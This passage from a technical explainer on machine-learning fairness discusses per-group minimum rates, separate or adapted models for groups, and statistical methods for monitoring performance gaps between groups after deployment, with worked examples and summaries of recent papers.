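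The developer still has to decide how high to set the minimum. Raising it to 75% would add about 80 errors, as in the earlier repair. A minimum also doesn't fully protect groups above it, since a shared model could lower group 1's rate from 75% to 70%. To prevent this, the developer can set each group's minimum at the target or at its rate under the pooled model, whichever is higher. OxonFair, an open-source toolkit, lets developers impose minimum rates.

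Positive-sum fairness is a related standard that accepts a wider gap as long as no group's performance falls. If a new model raised the true positive rates in the example from 75% and 37.5% to 85% and 42%, the gap would grow from 37.5 points to 43. A rule against widening the gap would reject the new model, but positive-sum fairness would accept it. The standard is reasonable for a diagnosis but less convincing where the groups compete, because group 1's larger gain may then reduce group 2's chances.

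### Separate models for each group

Minimum rates change how a developer uses a model's scores, but they don't make the scores more informative. Training a separate model for each group can do so if the same feature predicts different outcomes in different groups. Dwork and colleagues give an extreme example in which a positive value of one feature always goes with a positive outcome in the majority and a negative outcome in the minority. Separate models make no errors in this case, but a single linear model can't be right more than half the time in both groups, even if it receives the group as an input, because it has to give the feature the same weight for everyone.

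Their method, called decoupling, has three steps:

1. For each group, train several candidate models that label different numbers of people positive.
2. Define a joint loss that combines the errors in all groups with a penalty for differences between groups.
3. Calculate the joint loss for every combination of candidates, one per group, and keep the combination with the lowest value.

In the two-group example, the candidates can be different combinations of thresholds. If the joint loss is 0.8 times the overall error rate plus 0.2 times the gap in selection rates, a threshold of 0.5 in both groups gives 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.188. Lowering group 2's threshold to 0.3 leaves group 1's decisions unchanged and gives 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.164, the lowest joint loss of any combination.

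Among candidates that label the same number of people in a group positive, the method needs to keep only the most accurate, because it has the fewest false positives and the fewest false negatives. This makes the search quick for two groups, but the number of combinations grows fast with the number of groups. With 100 candidates per group, there are 10,000 combinations for two groups and a trillion for six.

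Small groups have too few records to train a good model of their own, so Dwork and colleagues borrow records from the other groups. Each borrowed record counts for a fraction θ of a record from the group itself. The developer can choose θ by testing several values on held-out data. The theory also gives a group size above which borrowing no longer improves the guarantee:

n ≥ (2/Δ²) log(2m/δ)

Here m is the number of possible models, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and Δ is the most that the difference in error between two models can vary from group to group. With m = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 10 percentage points, n is about 2,100. If the groups are more alike, with Δ = 5 points, borrowing stays useful up to about 8,500 records.

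Dwork and colleagues tested linear regressions on about 45 public datasets. Decoupling with borrowed records reduced the loss on many of them and increased it on fewer. Without borrowing, a single model that received the group as an input did much better than separate models on some datasets. The researchers used an arbitrary yes-or-no feature as the sensitive attribute, so the experiment shows when the technique predicts well but not how it affects real demographic groups.

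### Where splitting fails

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) describes and tests a safeguard that Ustun, Liu and Parkes proposed in 2019. The safeguard applies the two conditions of the fair-use test to each group's separate model, so no group should do better with the pooled model or with another group's model. It divides people by one attribute after another, in a tree, and looks for the division that best meets both conditions.

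Cai and colleagues' experiments show why a safeguard is necessary. The researchers compared a pooled logistic regression with two separate ones, divided by race, sex or age depending on the dataset. The table gives accuracy on new records, with the last column showing their own method, which learns its groups from the data.

| Dataset | Records | Pooled model | Separate models by attribute | Separate models for learned groups |
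|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48,842 | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |
| COMPAS, violent reoffending | 4,743 | 81.4% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |

Dividing the data by attribute lowered accuracy on all four, and by almost five points on the smallest. Each model is trained on only part of the data, so it is more likely to fit chance patterns.

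Combining attributes makes the groups smaller still. When Cai and colleagues trained a model for every combination of attributes in the COMPAS data on general reoffending, the six models violated the two conditions three times. Ustun and colleagues' tree needed only four models on the same data and violated the conditions once. But on violent reoffending, the tree violated them twice, while the models for every combination never did. So the tree reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and the developer still has to test the result on new data.

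Tan and colleagues found the same weakness in images. They trained a shared network with a separate final layer for each group. On a set of face photographs, the method reduced accuracy for the worse-served sex from 76.5% to 72.6%. But on the eye scans, where the groups were about the same size, it raised the AUC for the worse-served sex from 80.5% to 84.2%, more than any other method they tested.

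### Using a separate model only where it helps

Tan and colleagues' own method, FairSDE, lets a group fall back on the pooled model. It first trains a network whose internal features distinguish the groups as clearly as possible, whereas many fairness methods are designed to hide group membership. It then adds a final layer for each group and uses validation data to choose which groups should have their own model. Because any group can keep the pooled model, none can do worse on the validation data than it did with that model.

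Averaged over three runs, FairSDE improved the worst-served group's result in all ten combinations of image dataset and attribute. The gains were 0.4 to 0.9 points of AUC on medical images and 0.5 to 3 points of accuracy on faces. The method can still make the wrong choice because it relies on validation data. In one run on the eye scans, it rejected a separate model that would have been better for the group on the test data. The method also requires each new patient's group, and its guarantee weakens if future patients differ from those in the validation data.

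The rule for choosing between models also matters. One rule gives each group whichever model serves it better. Another picks the combination with the smallest gap, provided that no group does worse than under the pooled model. On the eye scans, the second rule kept the better-served sex on the pooled model in all three runs, and this group's average AUC was 82.9% instead of 83.5%. Neither sex was made worse off, but the better-served one missed an available improvement only because it would have widened the gap. Comparing each group's results only with the pooled model won't reveal this, so the developer should also compare them with the best model available for that group.

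Cai and colleagues' method doesn't need a sensitive attribute. A small neural network assigns each person to one of several logistic regressions, and training adjusts the assignment and the regressions together. Its higher accuracy in the table isn't surprising, since the combination is much more flexible than a single logistic regression. More importantly, "no harm" refers to the groups the network learns. It doesn't guarantee that women, for example, do as well as they did under the pooled model, and checking that requires records of sex. The learned groups can resemble demographic ones. In the data on general reoffending, non-white men under 45 made up a much larger share of one learned group than of the other.

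### Correcting only some predictions

*FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) uses one model for everyone but adjusts its calculations for some people. A small detector uses the network's internal features to estimate whether a person belongs to the minority group. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system switches on an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the network's calculations. Training moves the adapted features of a minority example closer to those of a majority example with the same true outcome, and further from those of a contrasting example.

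The table compares FairNet with pooled training and group DRO on the face photographs and sentence pairs familiar from the tests of group DRO.

| Method | Group labels it uses | Faces: overall accuracy | Faces: worst group | Sentences: overall accuracy | Sentences: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | None | 95.8% | 77.9% | 82.6% | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | In training | 94.0% | 87.4% | 80.8% | 78.2% |
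| FairNet | None | 95.8% | 82.3% | 82.5% | 73.1% |
| FairNet | Some, in training | 95.9% | 86.5% | 82.6% | 76.5% |
| FairNet | All, in training and use | 95.9% | 88.2% | 82.6% | 78.5% |

The detector preserves overall accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues left the adapter on for everyone, overall accuracy on faces fell from 95.9% to 94.1%, while the worst group's result hardly changed. But neither test involves a demographic attribute in the usual sense. On faces, the model predicts sex and the "sensitive attribute" is blond hair. On sentences, the attribute is the presence of a negation.

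The paper's title promises fairness "without performance loss", but its theorem covers only overall accuracy. Overall accuracy doesn't fall if

t/f ≥ ((1 − p)/p) × (c/g)

where t and f are the shares of the minority and the majority for whom the detector switches on the adapter, p is the minority's share of the population, g is the accuracy the adapter adds for the minority, and c is the accuracy it costs the majority. Suppose p is 10%, g is 10 points and c is 2 points, so the right-hand side is 1.8. A detector with t = 80% and f = 20% easily satisfies the condition, and overall accuracy rises by 0.44 points. The minority gains 8 points, but the majority loses 0.4.

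Zhou and colleagues did use race and gender in a test on hate speech. Adding an adapter for race and then one for gender to the language model DistilBERT reduced the gender gap in true positive rates from 13 points to 2, but widened the gender gap in selection rates from 7.4 points to 12.9. Overall accuracy stayed at about 80%. The paper's main results for this test give only gaps and overall accuracy, so readers can't tell whether the gap in true positive rates shrank because one group's rate rose or the other's fell.

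## Monitoring performance by group after release

A model can treat two groups alike when its developers test it at one hospital, but not at another hospital or at the same one a few years later. Developers therefore need to keep measuring its performance in each group after release. This is difficult because small groups have few records, some outcomes are never observed, and repeated checks produce false alarms. The standard tools offer little help. Narla points out that the open-source toolkits AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn evaluate a model at one point in time, and that none of the seven monitoring tests in a well-known checklist for machine-learning systems covers fairness.

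### What to report for each group

Suppose the 2,000 people in the two-group example are the cases from one quarter, and the threshold is 0.5. The developer could report these figures, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Figure | Group 1 | Measured on | Group 2 | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% (45–51) | 1,000 people | 24% (21–27) | 1,000 people |
| True positive rate | 75% (71–79) | 480 positives | 37.5% (31–44) | 240 positives |
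| False positive rate | 7.7% (5.4–10.0) | 520 negatives | 1.3% (0.5–2.1) | 760 negatives |
| Positive labels that are correct | 90% (87–93) | 400 labels | 90% (84–96) | 100 labels |
| Average score minus base rate | 0 points (−2.1 to 2.1) | 1,000 people | 0 points (−2.1 to 2.1) | 1,000 people |

The intervals in the first four rows come from the usual formula for a share p measured on n people:

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

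The groups are the same size, but group 2 has half as many positives, so its true positive rate is less certain. The last row is a crude check on calibration. If there are enough people, the developer can repeat it for each score range, although binned estimates of calibration error tend to be too high in small groups.

The developer should also record how many people's group or outcome is unknown, and whether people stated their group or the developer inferred it. Without these details, a reader can't interpret a result that shows no disparity. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, note that an audit may find no disparity because there is none, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small to show one.

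### How many people a reliable figure needs

Solving the formula for n gives the number of people needed for a margin of error m:

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a true positive rate of 75% with a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 288 people who are truly positive. A group with a base rate of 24% therefore needs about 1,200 people. If the outcome is death and 1% of patients die, the group needs about 28,800.

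The gap between two groups is less certain than either group's rate, because its variance is the sum of both variances. Estimating the gap with the same margin requires 576 positives in each group, which means 1,200 people in a group with a base rate of 48% and 2,400 in a group with a base rate of 24%. With that many positives, a test would still detect a true gap of 5 points only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 1,180 positives in each group.

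Even a large dataset can be too small to measure a performance gap between groups precisely. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used data from about 34,000 operations at US veterans' hospitals to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of surgery. The true positive rate was 8.6 points higher for women than for men, but the 95% interval ran from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher. The interval was wide because women had fewer than a tenth of the operations and only about 1% of all patients died.

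### Intersecting groups

Checking sex and race separately can miss disparities between groups defined by both, a problem researchers call fairness gerrymandering. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants in four groups and approves 20% of minority women, 60% of minority men, 60% of majority women and 20% of majority men. Women and men both have an approval rate of 40%, and so do the minority and the majority.

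But when a developer checks every combination of attributes, some groups are too small to evaluate reliably. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and six Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race, eight have fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often leave such groups out or merge them into "other", which can hide harm to them.

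Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 32 groups at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. A Bonferroni correction lowers the level of each test to 0.16%, which makes real gaps in small groups even harder to detect.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, choose the test based on the group's size. They use the standard formula if at least 30 people in the group and at least 30 outside it received each label. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all selection rates as equally likely and then updates using the group's records. For a group of 12 people, two of them selected, the standard formula gives an interval of −4% to 38%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Bayesian interval is 5% to 45%.

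They also calculate how large a group must be for a significant disadvantage to be detectable. If a model rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten shows a significant disadvantage only if the model rejects at least nine of them. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, and a group of exactly 35 shows a significant disadvantage only if all of them are rejected. In a smaller group, the absence of a significant gap is not evidence that the model is fair.

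### Pooling information across groups

Herlihy and colleagues estimate a small group's performance partly from related groups. Their regression adds up an overall level, an effect for each sex, age band and race, and extra effects for combinations. A penalty shrinks the effects that the data don't clearly support. The estimate for older Hispanic women therefore draws on data from other women, other older people and other Hispanic patients.

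Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, use a similar model with a different way of setting the amount of shrinkage. In a simplified version for one group, the estimate is

w × measured rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here the predicted rate comes from the group's separate attributes. The other terms are τ, how far groups typically differ from such predictions, σ², the variance of a single result, and n, the size of the group. Suppose the predicted error rate is 20%, τ is 5 points and σ² is 0.16. If the model is wrong about three of the group's six members, w is 0.09 and the estimate is 23%. If it is wrong about 300 of 600 members, w is 0.90 and the estimate is 47%.

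SureMap assumes that measured rates are roughly normally distributed and that σ² is the same in every group, which Khodak and colleagues call a strong assumption. A more serious concern is that a small group may not resemble the groups whose data are used to adjust its estimate. Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" for discrimination against Black women that neither race nor sex explains alone. In a group of six people, pooling would hide most of such an effect, so developers should publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimate. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes a related problem with a fairness measure that smooths small groups' figures. When there are many attributes, the measure's value depends mainly on the smoothing parameter.

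Customers of the same AI model can also help one another estimate its performance by group. SureMap can use group averages and counts from other customers and doesn't need their individual records. In Khodak and colleagues' tests, data from even one other source made the estimates more accurate.

Small groups cause the same trouble in training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, argue that limited data can't guarantee fairness for every combination of attributes. Their method covers only combinations above a minimum size, plus every group defined by one attribute, so that ignoring the small combinations can't open a gap between, say, women and men. One term in their bound on the error of the measured gap is proportional to

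√(log(2nM) / n_min)

where n is the number of records, M the number of groups covered and n_min the size of the smallest. With 5,000 records, going from 32 groups to 64 raises this term by only 3%, but halving the smallest group raises it by 41%. The method outperformed earlier ones on benchmark datasets, especially when many combinations were tiny. Those tiny groups still have no guarantee of their own.

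### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected ones would have. Suppose that in the two-group example, a positive label means approval and the truly positive people are those who would repay. In group 2, the lender approves 100 people, of whom 90 repay, and rejects 900, of whom 150 would have repaid. The lender knows only about the 90 who repaid, all of whom it approved, so it measures a true positive rate of 100%. The measured rate is also 100% in group 1. The true rates are 75% in group 1 and 37.5% in group 2, but the lender's records don't show this 37.5-point gap. The lender can reliably measure only the share of approved applicants who repay, which is 90% in both groups.

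One remedy is to approve some rejected applicants at random. If the lender approves a tenth of them, it makes 90 extra loans in group 2, and about 15 are repaid. Each of those 15 borrowers represents ten rejected applicants, so the estimated number of missed repayers is 150 and the true positive rate is 90/240, or 37.5%. This estimate could fall anywhere from about 29% to 53% by chance. The experiment is also expensive, because about 123 of the 150 extra loans across both groups would default.

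The lender can reduce the cost by sampling more heavily among applicants just below the threshold, then weighting each applicant by how underrepresented similar applicants are in the sample. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses such weights to audit a model with data collected for another purpose. Large weights slow detection. In the paper's bound on detection time, raising the largest weight from 1 to 10 multiplies the main term by 100. Weighting cannot recover outcomes for kinds of applicants who have no chance of approval.

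Predictions can also change the outcomes used to evaluate them. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would return to hospital without extra care, and extra care prevents 20 of those returns. Only 40% of the flags then appear correct. If the extra care works better in one group, the model looks less accurate for that group.

Outcomes also take time to observe. Davis and colleagues left out the last three months of 2023 to allow time for patient follow-up. Selection rates, average scores and the share of missing features are available immediately, so developers can use them as early warnings.

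### When fairness does not carry over

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed better in Boston generally performed better elsewhere too, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of diagnostic task and attribute, models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but weak. But the correlation was 0.98 when the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the groups were age bands.

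They also measured how much each group contributed to a new gap. One model, trained on Californian X-rays to recognize images without disease, had almost equal false positive rates (the share of ill patients it labeled healthy) for women and men in California. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 points higher than in California for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points between the sexes.

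Across 42 test settings outside the training site, models whose internal features revealed the least about patients' attributes had smaller gaps between groups, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the training site. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ overstates the strength of this evidence. A comparison of 42 settings can't produce such a small value, which probably comes from treating 1,000 resamples as separate observations.

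A gap in true positive rates can open between groups even while the scores stay calibrated. In the two-group example, a threshold of 0.3 gives group 2 a true positive rate of 70.8%. Suppose that at another site, group 2 has 100 people with a score of 0.9, 100 with 0.4 and 800 with 0.1, and the scores are still calibrated. Of the group's 210 positives, 130 are above the threshold, so the true positive rate falls to 62%.

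Gaps between groups also change over time at the same institutions. Davis and colleagues trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia, and followed them until 2023, using 1.74 million operations in all. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but fell faster for Black patients. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models.

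Updating the models for everyone did not reliably close these gaps. The researchers recalibrated each model two to six times, whenever its overall calibration deteriorated. This returned the accuracy gap between the sexes almost to its original size for readmission and partway for death, but made no difference for pneumonia. A narrowing gap can also mislead. The pneumonia model's calibration had become more similar for women and men only because it had got worse for men. Recalibration helped men more, which widened the calibration gap again.

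*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) presents a method intended to bound such changes in advance. It calculates the largest gap a model could have in any population within a chosen distance of the test data, measured by how far people's features would have to move. In the simplest version, each person's features can move by at most δ. Suppose the true positive rates in the test data are 75% for group 1 and 70% for group 2. If 3% of group 1's positives are close enough to the threshold to rise above it, and 4% of group 2's are close enough to fall below it, the rates could become 78% and 66%. The certified gap is therefore 12 points, compared with 5 in the test data.

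The certificate's usefulness depends on δ, which the developer has to choose before knowing how the population will change. The method also assumes that the recorded groups and outcomes are correct and that their shares stay the same. A change in base rate alone wouldn't affect true or false positive rates, but it would affect selection rates. If group 2's base rate doubled to 48% and its error rates at a threshold of 0.5 stayed the same, its selection rate would rise from 10% to about 19%, and the certificate would not cover this change.

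### Tests that allow continuous checking

The simplest approach is to run an ordinary significance test on fixed dates. But if a developer runs 12 independent monthly tests at the 5% level, a fair model has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A sequential test controls this risk over the whole period, so the developer can check after every case and stop the test when the evidence is strong enough.

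Chugg and colleagues' test works like a series of bets that the model is unfair. For equal opportunity, it compares one truly positive person from each group at a time:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next pair, choose a bet λ between −0.5 and 0.5, based on earlier pairs.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(Ŷ₁ − Ŷ₂), where Ŷ₁ and Ŷ₂ are the two people's labels (1 for positive, 0 for negative).
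4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, that is 20.

If the true positive rates are equal, the bets neither gain nor lose on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks it.

With a bet of 0.5, the wealth grows by half when only the person from group 1 gets a positive label, and halves when only the person from group 2 does. If the true positive rates are 75% and 37.5%, the wealth grows in 47% of pairs and halves in 9%, so it typically reaches 20 after about 24 pairs. If the rates are 75% and 70%, it takes about 960 pairs even with the best fixed bet. The actual test takes somewhat longer because it has to estimate the best bet from the data.

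To allow a gap of up to ε, the test plays two games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtracts ε from the difference in labels. The alarm level doubles to 2/α. (The paper's range of bets for this version includes negative ones. They would win when the gap is below ε, so a valid test has to exclude them.)

The betting test kept false alarms at the intended rate on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without correction was occasionally faster, but only with a false-alarm rate of about half or more. When corrected for repetition, the ordinary test was usually slower than the betting test. The betting test also detected when an unfair model replaced a fair one, but it can miss a short-lived gap.

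The method in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) updates an estimate of the gap after every observation. Its error bounds hold either at all times simultaneously or, in a weaker version, at each time separately. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) covers the case where an auditor can only query the model. Scores give the auditor more information than labels, but a test based on scores only approximates a test of the decisions.

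For quarterly figures, a developer can use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Narla also uses. Each quarter, the developer adds the gap minus an allowance to a running total, which is reset to zero if it turns negative. Suppose the allowance is 7 points, the alarm level for the total is 10, and the measured gap is 10 points every quarter, with a margin of error of 6. Each quarter's interval runs from 4 to 16 points and includes the allowance, so checking each quarter separately never raises an alarm. The cumulative sum rises by 3 points a quarter and passes the alarm level in the fourth quarter, when it reaches 12.

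The alarm level is hard to set. In simulations of 16 diseases, Roy and colleagues found that false alarms and missed changes depended much more on the sample of patients than on the disease. An alarm level that worked for one sample failed for others. Developers should therefore test the level on many resampled histories of their own data rather than on a single past period.

### Finding the cause before retraining

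When an alarm shows that a gap between groups has changed, it helps to find the cause before retraining the model, because retraining won't fix a faulty data feed. The first check is to run a stored set of old records through the current model. If the scores differ from the original ones, the model or its software has changed. If they are the same, the cause is in the new people or their data.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, divide a group's change in average loss into two parts:

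E₁[Z₁] − E₀[Z₀] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Z₀ and Z₁ are the average losses for people with given features before and after the change, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over the group's old and new members. The first part comes from a change in the mix of people, and the second from a change in the relationship between features and outcomes.

The table applies this to group 2 at a threshold of 0.5, using the score as the only feature.

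| Score | People before | Errors before | People after | Errors expected at old rates | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 700 | 70 | 500 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 1,000 | 220 | 270 |

The error rate rises from 16% to 27%. Six points of the increase arise because more people have uncertain scores. Retraining on the same features won't reduce these errors, but better features might. The other five points arise because people with a score of 0.1 are now positive twice as often as before. Recalibration would correct their scores to 0.2, still below the threshold, so the model would label them negative and make the same errors. Retraining would reduce these errors only if the original features can now pick out people among them who are more likely than not to be positive.

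Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, tests whether either part has caused an unacceptable loss in any sufficiently large subgroup, then looks for the variables responsible. In one test, a model that predicts hospital readmission lost 6.1% of its accuracy overall when it was moved to another hospital, but 15.4% in a subgroup with 42% of the patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, a variable that the two hospitals turned out to extract differently. After the researchers corrected this, the loss from a different mix of patients was no longer significant.

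When a model needs retraining, it may help to update it only for the affected people. Singh and colleagues applied a Nebraska model of public health insurance coverage to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC from 69.2% to 73.0%, and updating it only for the affected subgroup raised the AUC to 74.8%. The intervals overlap, so the advantage is uncertain.

Diagnostic tools can also fail without warning. Roy and colleagues' tool identified the cause of a disparity in all 144 controlled cases. But when they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was the cause, and nothing in its output revealed the failure.

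### A monitoring procedure

1. Before release, choose the groups, the measures that reflect harm, the largest acceptable gap and a minimum rate for each group. The minimum catches a gap that narrows because one group's results got worse.
2. Set review dates from the sample sizes. If group 2 supplies 240 positives a quarter, estimating a gap in true positive rates to within 5 points takes 576, so a review every three quarters is realistic. Check selection rates and missing data monthly.
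3. Between reviews, run a sequential test on the most important gaps. Divide the accepted false-alarm rate among the tests, for example 1% for each of five.
4. Use two alarm levels. In a single betting test without a tolerance, a wealth of 10 could prompt a check of the data, and a wealth of 100 could prompt human review of the affected decisions. A fair model reaches these levels with a probability of at most 10% and 1%.
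5. After an alarm, check the model version first, then the definitions of the variables, the missing outcomes, the mix of people and the relationship between scores and outcomes.
6. Compare any repair with the current model in every group, on new records. For gaps in error rates, Roy and colleagues found that separate thresholds helped in all 48 simulated tests, while recalibrating each group helped in only 19.
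7. Restart the sequential test after the repair, and record the change.

### Monitoring when group data must be deleted

Davis and colleagues could track performance gaps between groups for a decade because the veterans' hospitals had kept records of each patient's race and sex. In the EU, Article 4a's deletion rule makes such a long study difficult.

Keeping totals instead of individual records eases the conflict. Quarterly counts of people, outcomes and labels in each group are enough to calculate error rates, intervals and cumulative sums. The betting test needs even less stored data, because it can discard each pair after updating the wealth and the few running totals that determine the next bet.

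But a developer who has kept only each group's error rate can't later examine older women separately or find out whether the mix of people has changed. Developers should therefore decide before deleting the data which tables to keep, such as counts of people and positives by group and score range, and leave out cells so small that they could identify someone. For questions these tables can't be used to answer, they will need to collect a new sample.
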